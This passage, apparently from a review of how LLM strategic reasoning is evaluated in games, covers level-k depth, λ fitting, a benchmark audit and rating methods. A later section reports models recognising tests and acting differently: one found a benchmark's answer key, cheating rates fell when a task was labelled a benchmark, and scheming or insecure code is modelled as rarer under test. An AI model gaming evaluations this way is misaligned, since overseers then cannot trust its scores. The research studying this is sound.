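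Many of the fitted depths mean very little. If the precision, γ, is zero, players at every level choose at random, so any depth fits the data equally well. In one game, where players had a 90% chance of facing one payoff table and a 10% chance of facing another, five of the main models shared the highest depth, 4.225. For three of the five (o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus), the fitted precision was zero to three decimal places and the formula predicted their choices no better than chance. GLM-4's precision was zero in 12 of the 13 games, but the results table still lists depths between 0.17 and 1.49 for it in those games.

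The depths also vary greatly between games. o1's ranged from 4.74 in a competitive game to 0.07 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Jia and colleagues interpret such differences as strengths in different kinds of game, which is reasonable, but it means no single depth describes the model. The 0.07 is hard to believe because it implies that o1 chose at random 93% of the time, yet the formula's reported fit for that game is nearly perfect. One of the two numbers is probably wrong.

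Another problem is that a depth parameter can fit a player's choices without describing how the player made them. Nearly all of the o1 reasoning traces that the researchers examined included a plan to use minimax, which means choosing the move with the least bad worst outcome. o1 had the greatest fitted depth in the competitive games, yet it seems to have followed a rule that doesn't require any view of what the opponent believes.

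### An audit of one λ benchmark

In March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun released a benchmark that used λ to measure language models' strategic sophistication. They then checked it against the raw transcripts and published a correction, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which covers 1,855 interactions among seven models in four games and an auction.

One of the games is about bluffing. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and sets the level at which it will challenge the other player's claim. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the accused gains 2.

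The most damaging error came from a 1,024-token limit on replies. Some models used all their tokens (pieces of words) on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program silently replaced with a move. In the bluffing game, the substitute was an honest-looking claim of 1, which accounted for 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the substitute was a defection, which accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's moves. The first release had described these defections as strategic timing and given Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10. In the auction, the substitute was the equilibrium bid, so a model that didn't answer appeared to bid perfectly.

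These substitutions also inflated the other models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, because those models were credited with wins against opponents that weren't really playing. The first release's headline finding was a strong negative correlation (−0.95) between skill at bluffing and skill at judging what a partner knows. Only four models had usable data on both skills, too few to support any conclusion, so the researchers withdrew the finding.

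The benchmark for good bluffing was also wrong. The first release compared models with an equilibrium bluff rate of 0.340, which the researchers had derived from simplified payoffs that the program didn't use. They have now solved the actual game and found an equilibrium in which players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do, so the bluff rate for numbers up to 3 is 2/3. A claim of 3 or more is then a bluff one time in three, and challenging it earns 4 × ⅓ − 2 × ⅔ = 0 on average, so the opponent does equally well by challenging or staying quiet.

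The first release reported that the models converged to within 4% of 0.340, but that target was incorrect. The release also counted empty answers as honest claims, which lowered the bluff rate in the last two rounds to 0.34. Among real answers, the rate was 0.52.

A third error reversed a result about wording. The researchers had described the bluffing game as a story about claims and challenges, in formal language, and as a bare list of payoffs. The first release wrongly reported that bluffing disappeared under the second and third descriptions. The analysis program had looked for the moves in a part of the log that was empty for those versions, and had returned zero instead of reporting missing data.

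| Model | Story | Formal | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |

The correct bluff rates show no effect on Claude Haiku and an eightfold increase for GPT-4o-mini. The cause is uncertain, because only the story version used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of legal claims more prominently. But a parameter fitted to GPT-4o-mini's choices under one description wouldn't describe its play under another.

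### Does λ predict anything?

After removing the empty answers, Pechon-Elkins and Chun could estimate λ in the bluffing game for five models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, at 1.11, and Claude Haiku the lowest, at 0.53. In the prisoner's dilemma, λ was zero for every model that could be measured, although these models cooperated at least 85% of the time and were not choosing at random. The likely reason is the same one that gave Leaning a zero. The formula mostly treats defection as the better move, so a player who reliably cooperates gets a λ of zero.

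The researchers then tested whether λ could predict choices left out of the fit. They looked only at whether a player with a number up to 3 bluffed, and scored each method by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a coin flip scores −0.693. The λ formula scored between −0.680 and −0.693 for the five models, so it was hardly better than a coin flip. Predictions from a single bluff rate per model, with no strategic theory, scored between −0.363 and −0.650.

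For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, the equilibrium rate of 2/3 did as well as each model's own rate, but this seems to be a coincidence. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, while equilibrium players never bluff with a 3.

This is strong evidence against these λ values but weaker evidence against quantal response in general. The λ formula still used the simplified payoffs from the first release and fixed assumptions about what each player expected of its opponent. A fit based on the real payoffs might predict better. The researchers now treat λ as a descriptive summary that depends on the payoffs and the model, and no longer compare it with human λ values.

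λ also mixes a model's preferences with its sampling temperature, because both control how random the choices are. All of these games ran at a temperature of 1, so the data can't separate the two.

### Why many games can't reveal depth

Defecting always gives a higher payoff in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so players at levels 1, 2 and 10 all defect, and a defection shows only that the player is probably not at level 0. In the small game, if level 0 chooses at random, Row's best move is A at level 1, B at levels 2 and 3, A at levels 4 and 5, B at levels 6 and 7, and so on. A Row player who always chooses A could be at level 1, 4, 5, 8 or 9.

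*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) points out the same flaw in a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure reasoning depth. Two players each claim part of a pool and get nothing if their claims exceed it. If a level-0 player claims 7 of 10 coins, level 1 claims the remaining 3, and level 2 claims 7 again. Level 2 always makes the same claim as level 0, whatever that claim is, so the game can't distinguish them.

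They therefore require each level up to some maximum to lead to a different move, and build four games that meet this condition. In one game, two players each request a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 extra for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests the maximum, 70. The best reply is 68, which earns 68 + 24 = 92, and the best reply to 68 is 66. The request falls by 2 with each further level, so a level-10 player requests 50.

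A model could get this right by noticing the pattern and subtracting 2 repeatedly. That shortcut is harder to use in another of the games, which has five players in a ring. A player gains a bonus for choosing exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side, and a smaller bonus for choosing exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other. The moves from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Level 10 returns to 20, so this game can identify depths only up to 9, while the other three can identify depths up to 10.

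In one of two tests, Zhang and Sarkar told four models how deeply the opponent reasoned. Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one level short at greater depths, though it calculated the individual replies correctly.

When the models instead had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past moves, their accuracy was 81% to 91% in the request game, 55% to 66% in the ring, 10% to 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. So even in games designed to reveal depth, a model's success at one game is a poor predictor of its success at another.

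When a model is told its opponent's level, the test measures whether it can carry out a given number of reasoning steps, which is a capability. A depth fitted to ordinary play is closer to a propensity, since it reflects how many steps the model takes without being told. A model that can reason ten levels deep might still sensibly stop at level 2 against people.

### Beliefs and actions

Both formulas depend on what a player expects its opponent to do, which researchers usually have to assume. Suppose Column plays A 80% of the time but Leaning expects it to do so 45% of the time. Using the true figure gives Leaning a λ of 0.20, and using its own expectation gives 1.62. A low λ could therefore mean that a player has wrong beliefs or that it acts poorly on correct ones.

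In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by comparing the information about an opponent in a model's internal activity with the model's stated beliefs and its actions. They trained linear predictors, called probes, to read hidden facts about a game from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In four of five tests, including guessing an opponent's card in a poker game, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs.

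The models made poor use of this information. In 1,000 repeated games with two moves, the best reply to the opponent's strategy, as read by the probe, would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. Llama's play got only 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible play. The models would also have done better by acting on their stated beliefs, so the probe's greater accuracy can't fully explain the gap.

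Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When the best move was labeled A, the models often chose it with over 90% probability, but they chose it much less reliably when it was labeled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference was for the letter, not the position in the list. A preference like this could produce Leaning's 60/40 split without any response to payoffs, in which case a λ fitted to the results would reflect the labels rather than strategic reasoning.

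The word "belief" may overstate what a probe finds, since a probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. For the opponent's strategy, a predictor trained directly on the history of moves did nearly as well as the probe. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which probably made their play worse. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two moves but reopened in games with three.

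Zhang and Sarkar found a similar gap between the models' stated beliefs and their moves when the opponent was at level 9. The models usually identified this level correctly from past moves. The right reply was at the end of the range, such as 50 in the request game, but in 64 of 80 trials the models chose the level-0 move instead. Anyone fitting a depth to those choices would conclude that the models were non-strategic, although they had followed the opponent's reasoning through nine levels. In other situations, their stated beliefs and moves mostly agreed.

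### When a fitted parameter is worth reporting

A fitted parameter can be a useful capability metric if it meets four conditions.

1. **The data identify it.** Different values must predict noticeably different choices. Evaluators can check this by simulating players with known values and seeing whether the fit recovers them. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did this and recovered λ well from as few as 18 games, so a shortage of data was not their main problem. The check assumes that players follow the formula, however, so it can't show that a language model does. An estimate at the floor should appear as a limit ("λ is below 0.002") and not as a measurement.
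2. **It has no hidden unit.** A depth in levels already meets this condition. For λ, evaluators should put the payoffs on a common scale before fitting, and report that scale and the sampling temperature.
3. **It is stable across games.** A value fitted to some games should hold in others, and under new labels and descriptions. Current evidence is discouraging. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' choices varied with the game, the wording and what they knew about their opponents.
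4. **It predicts new choices better than a simple frequency.** The new choices should include different payoffs, because a frequency is hard to beat when nothing changes.

Jia and colleagues' depths fail the first condition in many games and the third in most. The corrected λ values fail the third and fourth. Zhang and Sarkar's depths come closest to meeting the conditions, since their games identify depth, which has no unit, but accuracy varies too much between games for one depth to describe a model. Until a parameter meets them all, evaluators should report how often a model chose each move in each situation, along with the payoffs. Readers can interpret those frequencies directly and fit better formulas to them later.

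## Do results in test games predict behaviour in real use?

Researchers often report the cooperation rate, the share of moves on which a model chooses the cooperative option. It is easy to understand, and a rate of 90% in the prisoner's dilemma sounds reassuring to a company that wants its agent to deal with other firms' agents.

But models that behave very differently can have the same cooperation rate. Suppose two models each play ten rounds. One defects in a single round chosen at random, while the other cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, when its partner can no longer retaliate. Both have a rate of 90%, but if the last round is a contract worth more than the other nine combined, the partner would much rather play with the first model. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that a cooperation rate can make this kind of opportunism look like goodwill in *M3-BENCH*, their set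 of 24 games that mix shared and conflicting interests.

### Why cooperation in a game may not carry over

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives four reasons why experiments with such games can't show how advanced agents will behave in real settings.

The games are very simple, so it is hard to generalise from them. In more complex games, a model may fail to cooperate only because it can't follow what is going on. Models also respond strongly to framing. The models described earlier, for example, no longer always cooperated once the moves had neutral labels. Famous games probably appear in the training data, which may affect how models play them.

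Another objection is that models don't pursue goals very competently, so they may cooperate by accident. This has become less convincing for the best models, which break even against equilibrium play in *GENSTRAT*'s solved games. The remaining objection is that models may recognise the game as a test and behave differently, because a puzzle about two prisoners looks nothing like the work that companies give to agents. This objection becomes more serious as models improve.

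### Do results carry over from one game to another?

Predicting a model's results in another game should be easier than predicting its behaviour in real use. *GENSTRAT*'s ratings did predict results in fresh games, but a newer experiment is less encouraging. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters play each other in five classic games, with 300 single-round runs per pairing:

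- In Chicken, each player dares or swerves, and the worst result is for both to dare.
- In Colonel Blotto, players divide a budget among several battlefields.
- In Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.
- In Stag Hunt, players choose between a safe reward and a larger one that requires both to cooperate.
- In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

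The correlation between model size and payoff varied by game. It was 0.66 in Cournot duopoly, 0.24 in Colonel Blotto and 0.12 in Stag Hunt. Over all five games, it was 0.37.

The table shows how much a company would lose by choosing one model on its overall score, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 100. It compares Qwen3.5 35B, which has the highest average, with the best model for each game. The last column shows the loss from choosing the model with the best average on the other four games, as a company would have to do if it had no results for the game it cared about.

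| Game | Best model | Its payoff | Loss with Qwen3.5 35B | Loss when choosing on the other four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Granite4.1 3B | 87.5 | 3.8 | 17.6 |
| Colonel Blotto | Granite4.1 3B | 50.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cournot duopoly | Llama3.3 70B | 48.9 | 6.9 | 22.9 |
| Stag Hunt | Qwen3.5 35B | 77.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vickrey auction | Granite4.1 3B | 74.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Average | | 67.7 | 2.8 | 8.7 |

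Picking a model at random would lose 7.6 points on average. An overall score that includes the game of interest therefore provides almost two-thirds of the possible benefit. Choosing a model by its results on the other four games did no better than picking at random. Five games are too few to show that this usually happens, and these are small models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a strategic score applies to an untested situation.

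The games reward different tendencies, which is part of the explanation. Granite4.1 8B dared in 96% of its Chicken rounds and scored 70, while the 3B and 30B versions never dared and scored about 87. In Cournot duopoly, the aggressive Llama models scored 40 to 49, while the Granite models, most of which were more cooperative, scored 8 to 26. *GENSTRAT*'s card games all reward taking chips from an opponent, which may be why its ratings carried over better.

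The loss also depends on what the buyer values. When Mammadli and colleagues gave cost the same weight as payoff, the cheap Granite4.1 3B came first in every game except Cournot duopoly. Choosing it for all five games would lose an average of only 1.4 points on this combined scale.

### Measuring properties instead of cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead of the cooperation rate. Researchers would study how each property affects interactions between agents and measure how strongly an agent has it. For example, one study found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. An evaluator could test whether a new agent reasons this way without prompting.

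The foundation's list has 27 properties in five groups:

- basic motives, such as altruism and spite
- understanding of itself and others
- communication and commitment, including deception and promise-keeping
- responses to social norms
- strategic ability, such as finding equilibria and resisting exploitation

Testing one property in many different tasks makes it easier to separate that property from framing and general reasoning ability. Some of these tasks may also look less like tests than a prisoner's dilemma does.

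*M3-BENCH* partly addresses this question by scoring behaviour, written reasoning and messages separately. On its hardest games, which involve hidden information and persuasion, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 94 for reasoning but 58 for communication, while GPT-5.1 scored 84 to 86 on all three measures. Xie and colleagues also found cooperative moves paired with opportunistic reasoning, which a cooperation rate would not show. However, a model's written reasoning may not have caused its move, and Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the reasoning, was also one of the models compared.

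The proposal's weak point is its list of properties, which came out of a workshop. The foundation asks whether omitting or misdefining an important property would make earlier results obsolete, and it acknowledges that many properties overlap. For instance, an agent that makes credible promises needs some understanding of the agent it is talking to.

Properties can also interact. Suppose ordinary agents cause a harmful outcome in 2% of negotiations, unusually persuasive agents in 4%, and agents that tend to deceive in 5%. Adding the two increases to the 2% baseline predicts 7% for an agent with both properties. But if persuasion makes deception much more effective, the real figure might be 40%, and studying one property at a time would never reveal it. Testing every pair would be a lot of work, since 27 properties form 351 pairs.

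The foundation would therefore keep simulated scenarios to test predictions. Researchers would measure agents' properties, predict the outcome of a negotiation, and then run it. If predictions fail mainly for agents that combine two particular properties, those properties probably interact. If agents with the same measured profile consistently behave differently, the list of properties is probably incomplete. The proposal is a sensible research plan, but it is not a better metric until researchers have run these tests.

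### Inability, unwillingness or a response to the test

A low rate of deception could mean that a model can't deceive, that it can but tends not to, or that it behaved honestly because it recognised that it was being tested. Changing the test conditions can distinguish between these explanations, but repeating the same test can't.

| Explanation | When asked to bluff in a game that allows it | When the setting looks like ordinary use |
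|---|---|---|
| Inability | Bluffs badly | Deception stays rare |
| Unwillingness | Bluffs well | Deception stays rare |
| Response to the test | Bluffs well | Deception becomes more common |

GPT-4o-mini seldom bluffed under one description of the audited bluffing game but often bluffed under the other two, which shows why the first comparison is useful.

Success at bluffing is strong evidence that a model can bluff, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have misunderstood the request, needed a better prompt, or held back. The evidence from failure is stronger if the model still fails across different prompts and after training on the task, and if it also does badly at related tasks such as predicting what others believe.

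The second comparison is harder to run, because evaluators can't be sure that a setting looks ordinary to the model. Evidence that a model is unwilling to do something also applies only to the model tested. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that current models' tendencies come largely from training them to be helpful and harmless, so they may be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes.

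### What recognising a test does to a score

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use a simple model to show what testing assumes. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if none of them finds deliberately insecure code. Users then run it 10,000 times. If the assistant writes insecure code at a rate r everywhere, its chance of passing is

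(1 − r)^1000

At r = 1%, this is about 1 in 23,000. A lower rate is harder to catch but also does less damage. The average number of insecure programs that reach users is 10,000 × r × (1 − r)^1000, which is at most about 3.7 for any r.

This guarantee requires r to be the same in tests and in use. If the assistant can recognise tests, the two rates may differ. A thousand clean tests would then be evidence only about the rate in tests, and running more wouldn't help. The assistant doesn't need to be conscious or have intentions for this to happen. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

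A test can still be informative when a model recognises it. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that tests provide no information about behaviour in use if a system can tell testing from use, acts strategically and cares only about what happens after release. If a model behaves the same way in both settings, recognising a test doesn't affect its results. But the score alone can't show whether a model does this, so the safe reading is that it describes how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

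When a model might not display an ability, its score is only a lower bound on that ability. A model that solves 60% of a set of biology problems may be able to solve some of the other 40%. The score is not even a lower bound unless the model used the ability being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its questions came from a web-research benchmark and found the answer key. Its correct answers were therefore not evidence that it could have done the research the questions called for.

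For tendencies, the score may be too high or too low. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

rate in test-like settings − rate in settings like ordinary use

A model that schemes in 5% of tests seems to meet a safety limit of 10%. But if its rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use, it schemes 25% of the time and fails. An average over both settings can't reveal this gap, because a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use has the same average, 50%, as one that behaves well half the time in both.

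Test results support some claims about real use better than others. "The model can do this" remains true if the model did it during the test. "The model does this at most 5% of the time" remains reasonable if the test made the behaviour more likely than ordinary use would. "The model does this 5% of the time" needs evidence that the model behaves similarly in both settings.

### How often do models recognise tests, and does it matter?

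In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

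These scores also have robustness problems. Changing the model that wrote the real-use transcripts could reorder the ranking, and this factor accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. Questions that brought out one model's awareness worked poorly on others. Li and colleagues ask the models directly, so they measure a capability. Their results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

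Readings of models' internal activity come closer to measuring whether models spontaneously recognise that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a software-repair benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point between perceived testing and perceived use for only five of 25 models. It also cites a finding that saying "this is a test" has little effect on what a model does next. However, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested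 reduced it. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

The newest models may change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a sentence to one coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from a single task, but on that task the 7% rate would poorly predict how Fable 5.2 behaves without the sentence.

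Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, since a reader can't correct a score without knowing the direction of the error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

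### How good is the evidence from tests?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property to grade. Three of the researchers graded each combination independently and settled differences by majority vote.

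| Question | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity: does the study measure the property? | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity: does it cover all important parts of the property? | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity: would the findings hold in real use? | 0 | 24 | 1 |

To be graded "reasonable" for external validity, a study must test a representative range of models under realistic conditions, use suitable prompts, and show that its results hold when the set-up changes. If models' awareness of being tested could affect the results, the study must also check or control for it. No study met this standard. The researchers call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome.

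The rubric is better at showing what a study lacks than at ranking studies, because nearly all of them get the same grade for content and external validity. The graders were unanimous on 60% of the grades, but 79% of their individual ratings were "caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one standard measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.24, though another that is less affected by lopsided ratings was 0.67.

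The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and later measurements have made its conclusion that situational awareness was "weakly implausible" out of date. It also gave less weight to a study of test recognition because models might have memorised public benchmarks. Memorisation matters for deciding whether a model understands its own situation, but much less for interpreting a score, since a model that recognises a test from memory can still behave differently than it would in real use.

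Better evidence would come from comparing tests with records of real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a step in this direction by comparing how often the model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. Similar rates make it more likely that the tests resemble use, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A more direct check would be to predict how often a behaviour should occur in use and then count how often it does. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to responsibly create realistic conditions for testing the most dangerous properties, such as a system copying itself to outside computers.

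## Where do the three properties conflict?

More data would remove some conflicts between robustness, interpretability and operational meaning. Others would remain even if every model had played every other model a million times, because two metrics can rank the same models differently even without noise.

### Conflicts that more data would remove

With little data, evaluators often have to choose between a steady score and a useful one. A 99% time horizon would need many more very short tasks, and an exploitability estimate from 25 moves has a large bias that more moves would fix.

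*GENSTRAT* shows how to separate noise from lasting disagreement. It estimates each model's strength on each of 50 games, then compares how much models differ in overall strength with how much their relative strength shifts from game to game. The variance from these shifts was 62% of the variance from overall strength in the raw estimates, and 34% after correction for noise. Nearly half of the apparent unevenness would therefore disappear with more matches, but a single number per model could not describe the rest.

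More matches don't always help, because it also matters which opponents a model plays. GPT-6 Astra and the two other newest models each met only three to five opponents. Repeating those pairings would narrow their margins of error without showing how they would do against other opponents.

### Robustness against interpretability

An Elo gap is easy to interpret because it gives the chance that one player beats another. Clone-invariant ratings don't change when someone adds copies of a player, but their gaps can't be interpreted this way.

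No formula can produce a score that is clone-invariant and also equals a model's average chance of winning. Suppose a model beats opponent B 90% of the time and opponent C 10% of the time, so its average is 50%. If eight more copies of B join the pool, the average rises to 82%. A score equal to that average must rise too, so it can't be clone-invariant.

The size of this conflict depends on the game results. If every pairing followed the Elo formula exactly, adding copies of a player would not change the ratings, given enough games. Copies matter when one number per player can't describe all the pairings, as in rock-paper-scissors. The evidence so far suggests that serious cycles of this kind are rare among current language models, so in a closed tournament Elo is easy to interpret and loses little robustness to copies.

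Marris and colleagues illustrate both sides with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same move. By changing which strategies were common in the population, they could make rock, paper or scissors rank first by average payoff. When most players stayed close to paper, scissors ranked first. Their deviation ratings were equal for all strategies in both the balanced population and the paper-heavy one. Equal ratings are better for someone worried about manipulation, but they don't show that a player who knows most opponents choose paper should pick scissors.

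Clone-invariant ratings can regain some of the lost meaning. Marris and colleagues split each model's rating into contributions from individual tasks, which showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong at generating code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. These contributions explain a rating, but they don't give a chance of winning. The ratings also depend on which equilibrium is chosen. Liu and colleagues compared the equilibrium they selected with 128 mixed equilibria of the same game. Three models that tied for first under another kind of equilibrium had different ratings under the selected one.

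Publishing the full table of head-to-head results avoids the conflict. Copying a model adds a row and a column but changes no existing entry, and each entry is still the chance that one model beats another. The drawback is that the table gets long, since twelve models have 66 pairings.

### Robustness against operational meaning

Exploitability holds whatever opponents a player meets, which makes it very robust. It may also describe an opponent that a user never meets.

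In the running game, suppose a share s of Column players know Row's strategy and play the best reply to it, while the rest play A 80% of the time. Leaning earns −0.2 against the first group and 0.6 against the second, so its average is

(1 − s) × 0.6 + s × (−0.2) = 0.6 − 0.8s

Steady earns 0.2 against everyone.

| Share playing the best reply | Leaning | Steady | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
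| 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 | Leaning |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Leaning |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.20 | Steady |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0.20 | Steady |

Exploitability ranks Steady first (0 versus 0.4), but average winnings against the 80% players rank Leaning first (0.6 versus 0.2). These figures are exact, so more rounds would not settle the disagreement. The better choice changes at s = 0.5, and neither metric includes s, which describes where someone will use the player.

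It also depends on how the other opponents play. If they choose A with probability q, the crossover is at

s = 1 − 0.4/q

At q = 80% this gives 0.5, but at q = 50% it gives 0.2. A user who misjudges ordinary opponents can therefore make the wrong choice even with a correct estimate of s.

The share can also refer to rounds instead of opponents. Suppose a supplier negotiates with the same agent 100 times, plays A 80% of the time at first, and switches to the best reply once it notices the agent's habit. Leaning is the better agent if that takes more than 50 rounds.

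Game theorists call the best strategy against this mixture a restricted Nash response. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a player who expects a fixed strategy with probability p and a rational opponent otherwise. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) treats p as the player's confidence in its picture of the opponent. In the running game, p is 1 − s.

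In the small game, safety and profit trade off one for one. Compared with Steady, Leaning gains 0.4 against the 80% players and risks 0.4 against a best reply. The trade-off can be better in larger games. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), one strategy against an opponent who called far too often captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exploitability of a full best reply. Against an opponent closer to equilibrium, low-risk strategies gained almost nothing, and the full best reply was the most exploitable strategy of all. An evaluator can show this trade-off by plotting gain against risk for several kinds of opponent.

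Exploitability, a worst-case score, also doesn't measure a model's ability to find an opponent's weakness. *GENSTRAT* tested models against programmed opponents in five solved games, scoring the worst possible response 0 and the best 1. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when they could read the opponent's program, but 0.81 and 0.71 when they couldn't. That difference matters to a company whose agent will face opponents with unknown habits.

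### Interpretability against operational meaning

In a game small enough to solve, an evaluator can calculate exactly how much each move gives up against equilibrium play, but the best models rarely give up anything in such games. In *GENSTRAT*'s solved games, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions gave up nothing. For the leading models as a group, the share fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third, where the researchers could score only two of 16 games.

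Harder games separate the models better, but if nobody can solve a game, it is unclear whether a player won a chip by planning well, by reading the opponent or because the opponent blundered. Playing more matches would measure the margin more precisely but would not show what caused it. Faster solvers would help, though real negotiations are much further from being solvable.

The same problem arises with the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperation rate is easy to interpret but may not predict how an agent treats a business partner. A simulated market is more like real business dealings, but profit is harder to interpret because it depends on pricing, memory and luck as well as strategy.

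This conflict is only a tendency. *GENSTRAT* measures models' strengths in chips, a readable unit, and those strengths still predicted how models ranked in a new market game and a negotiation. They have not yet been tested in the same way against results in real use.

### The trade-off between diversity and stability

A leaderboard that covers many kinds of task is more likely to include the ones a user cares about, but its ranking may be less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, using the election comparison described earlier, in which tasks vote on models.

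They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, from ordinal ones, which combine only the rankings. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting from 1950, applies to the ordinal kind. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task always decides the order.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if every task ranks X above Y, so does the benchmark.
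- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- **Universality:** the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task results.

Ranking models by their average win rate, as the benchmark suite HELM does, breaks the independence condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank three models:

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after W joins |
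|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y tie with 10 wins each. The newcomer W finishes directly behind Y on every task, which gives Y nine more wins and X only six. Y now leads by 19 to 16, although no task has changed its order of X, Y and Z. (The paper gives X 17 wins, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how large such effects are, and it doesn't cover cardinal benchmarks, so Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. Their diversity score is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and 1 when the rankings are unrelated. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the irrelevant change that would disturb the overall ranking most. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of each task's correct answers with random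 ones. For ordinal benchmarks, they added models from the bottom 80% and checked whether the top 20% changed order.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. In the worst case, 54% of pairs swapped places on OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82, compared with 12% on SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13.

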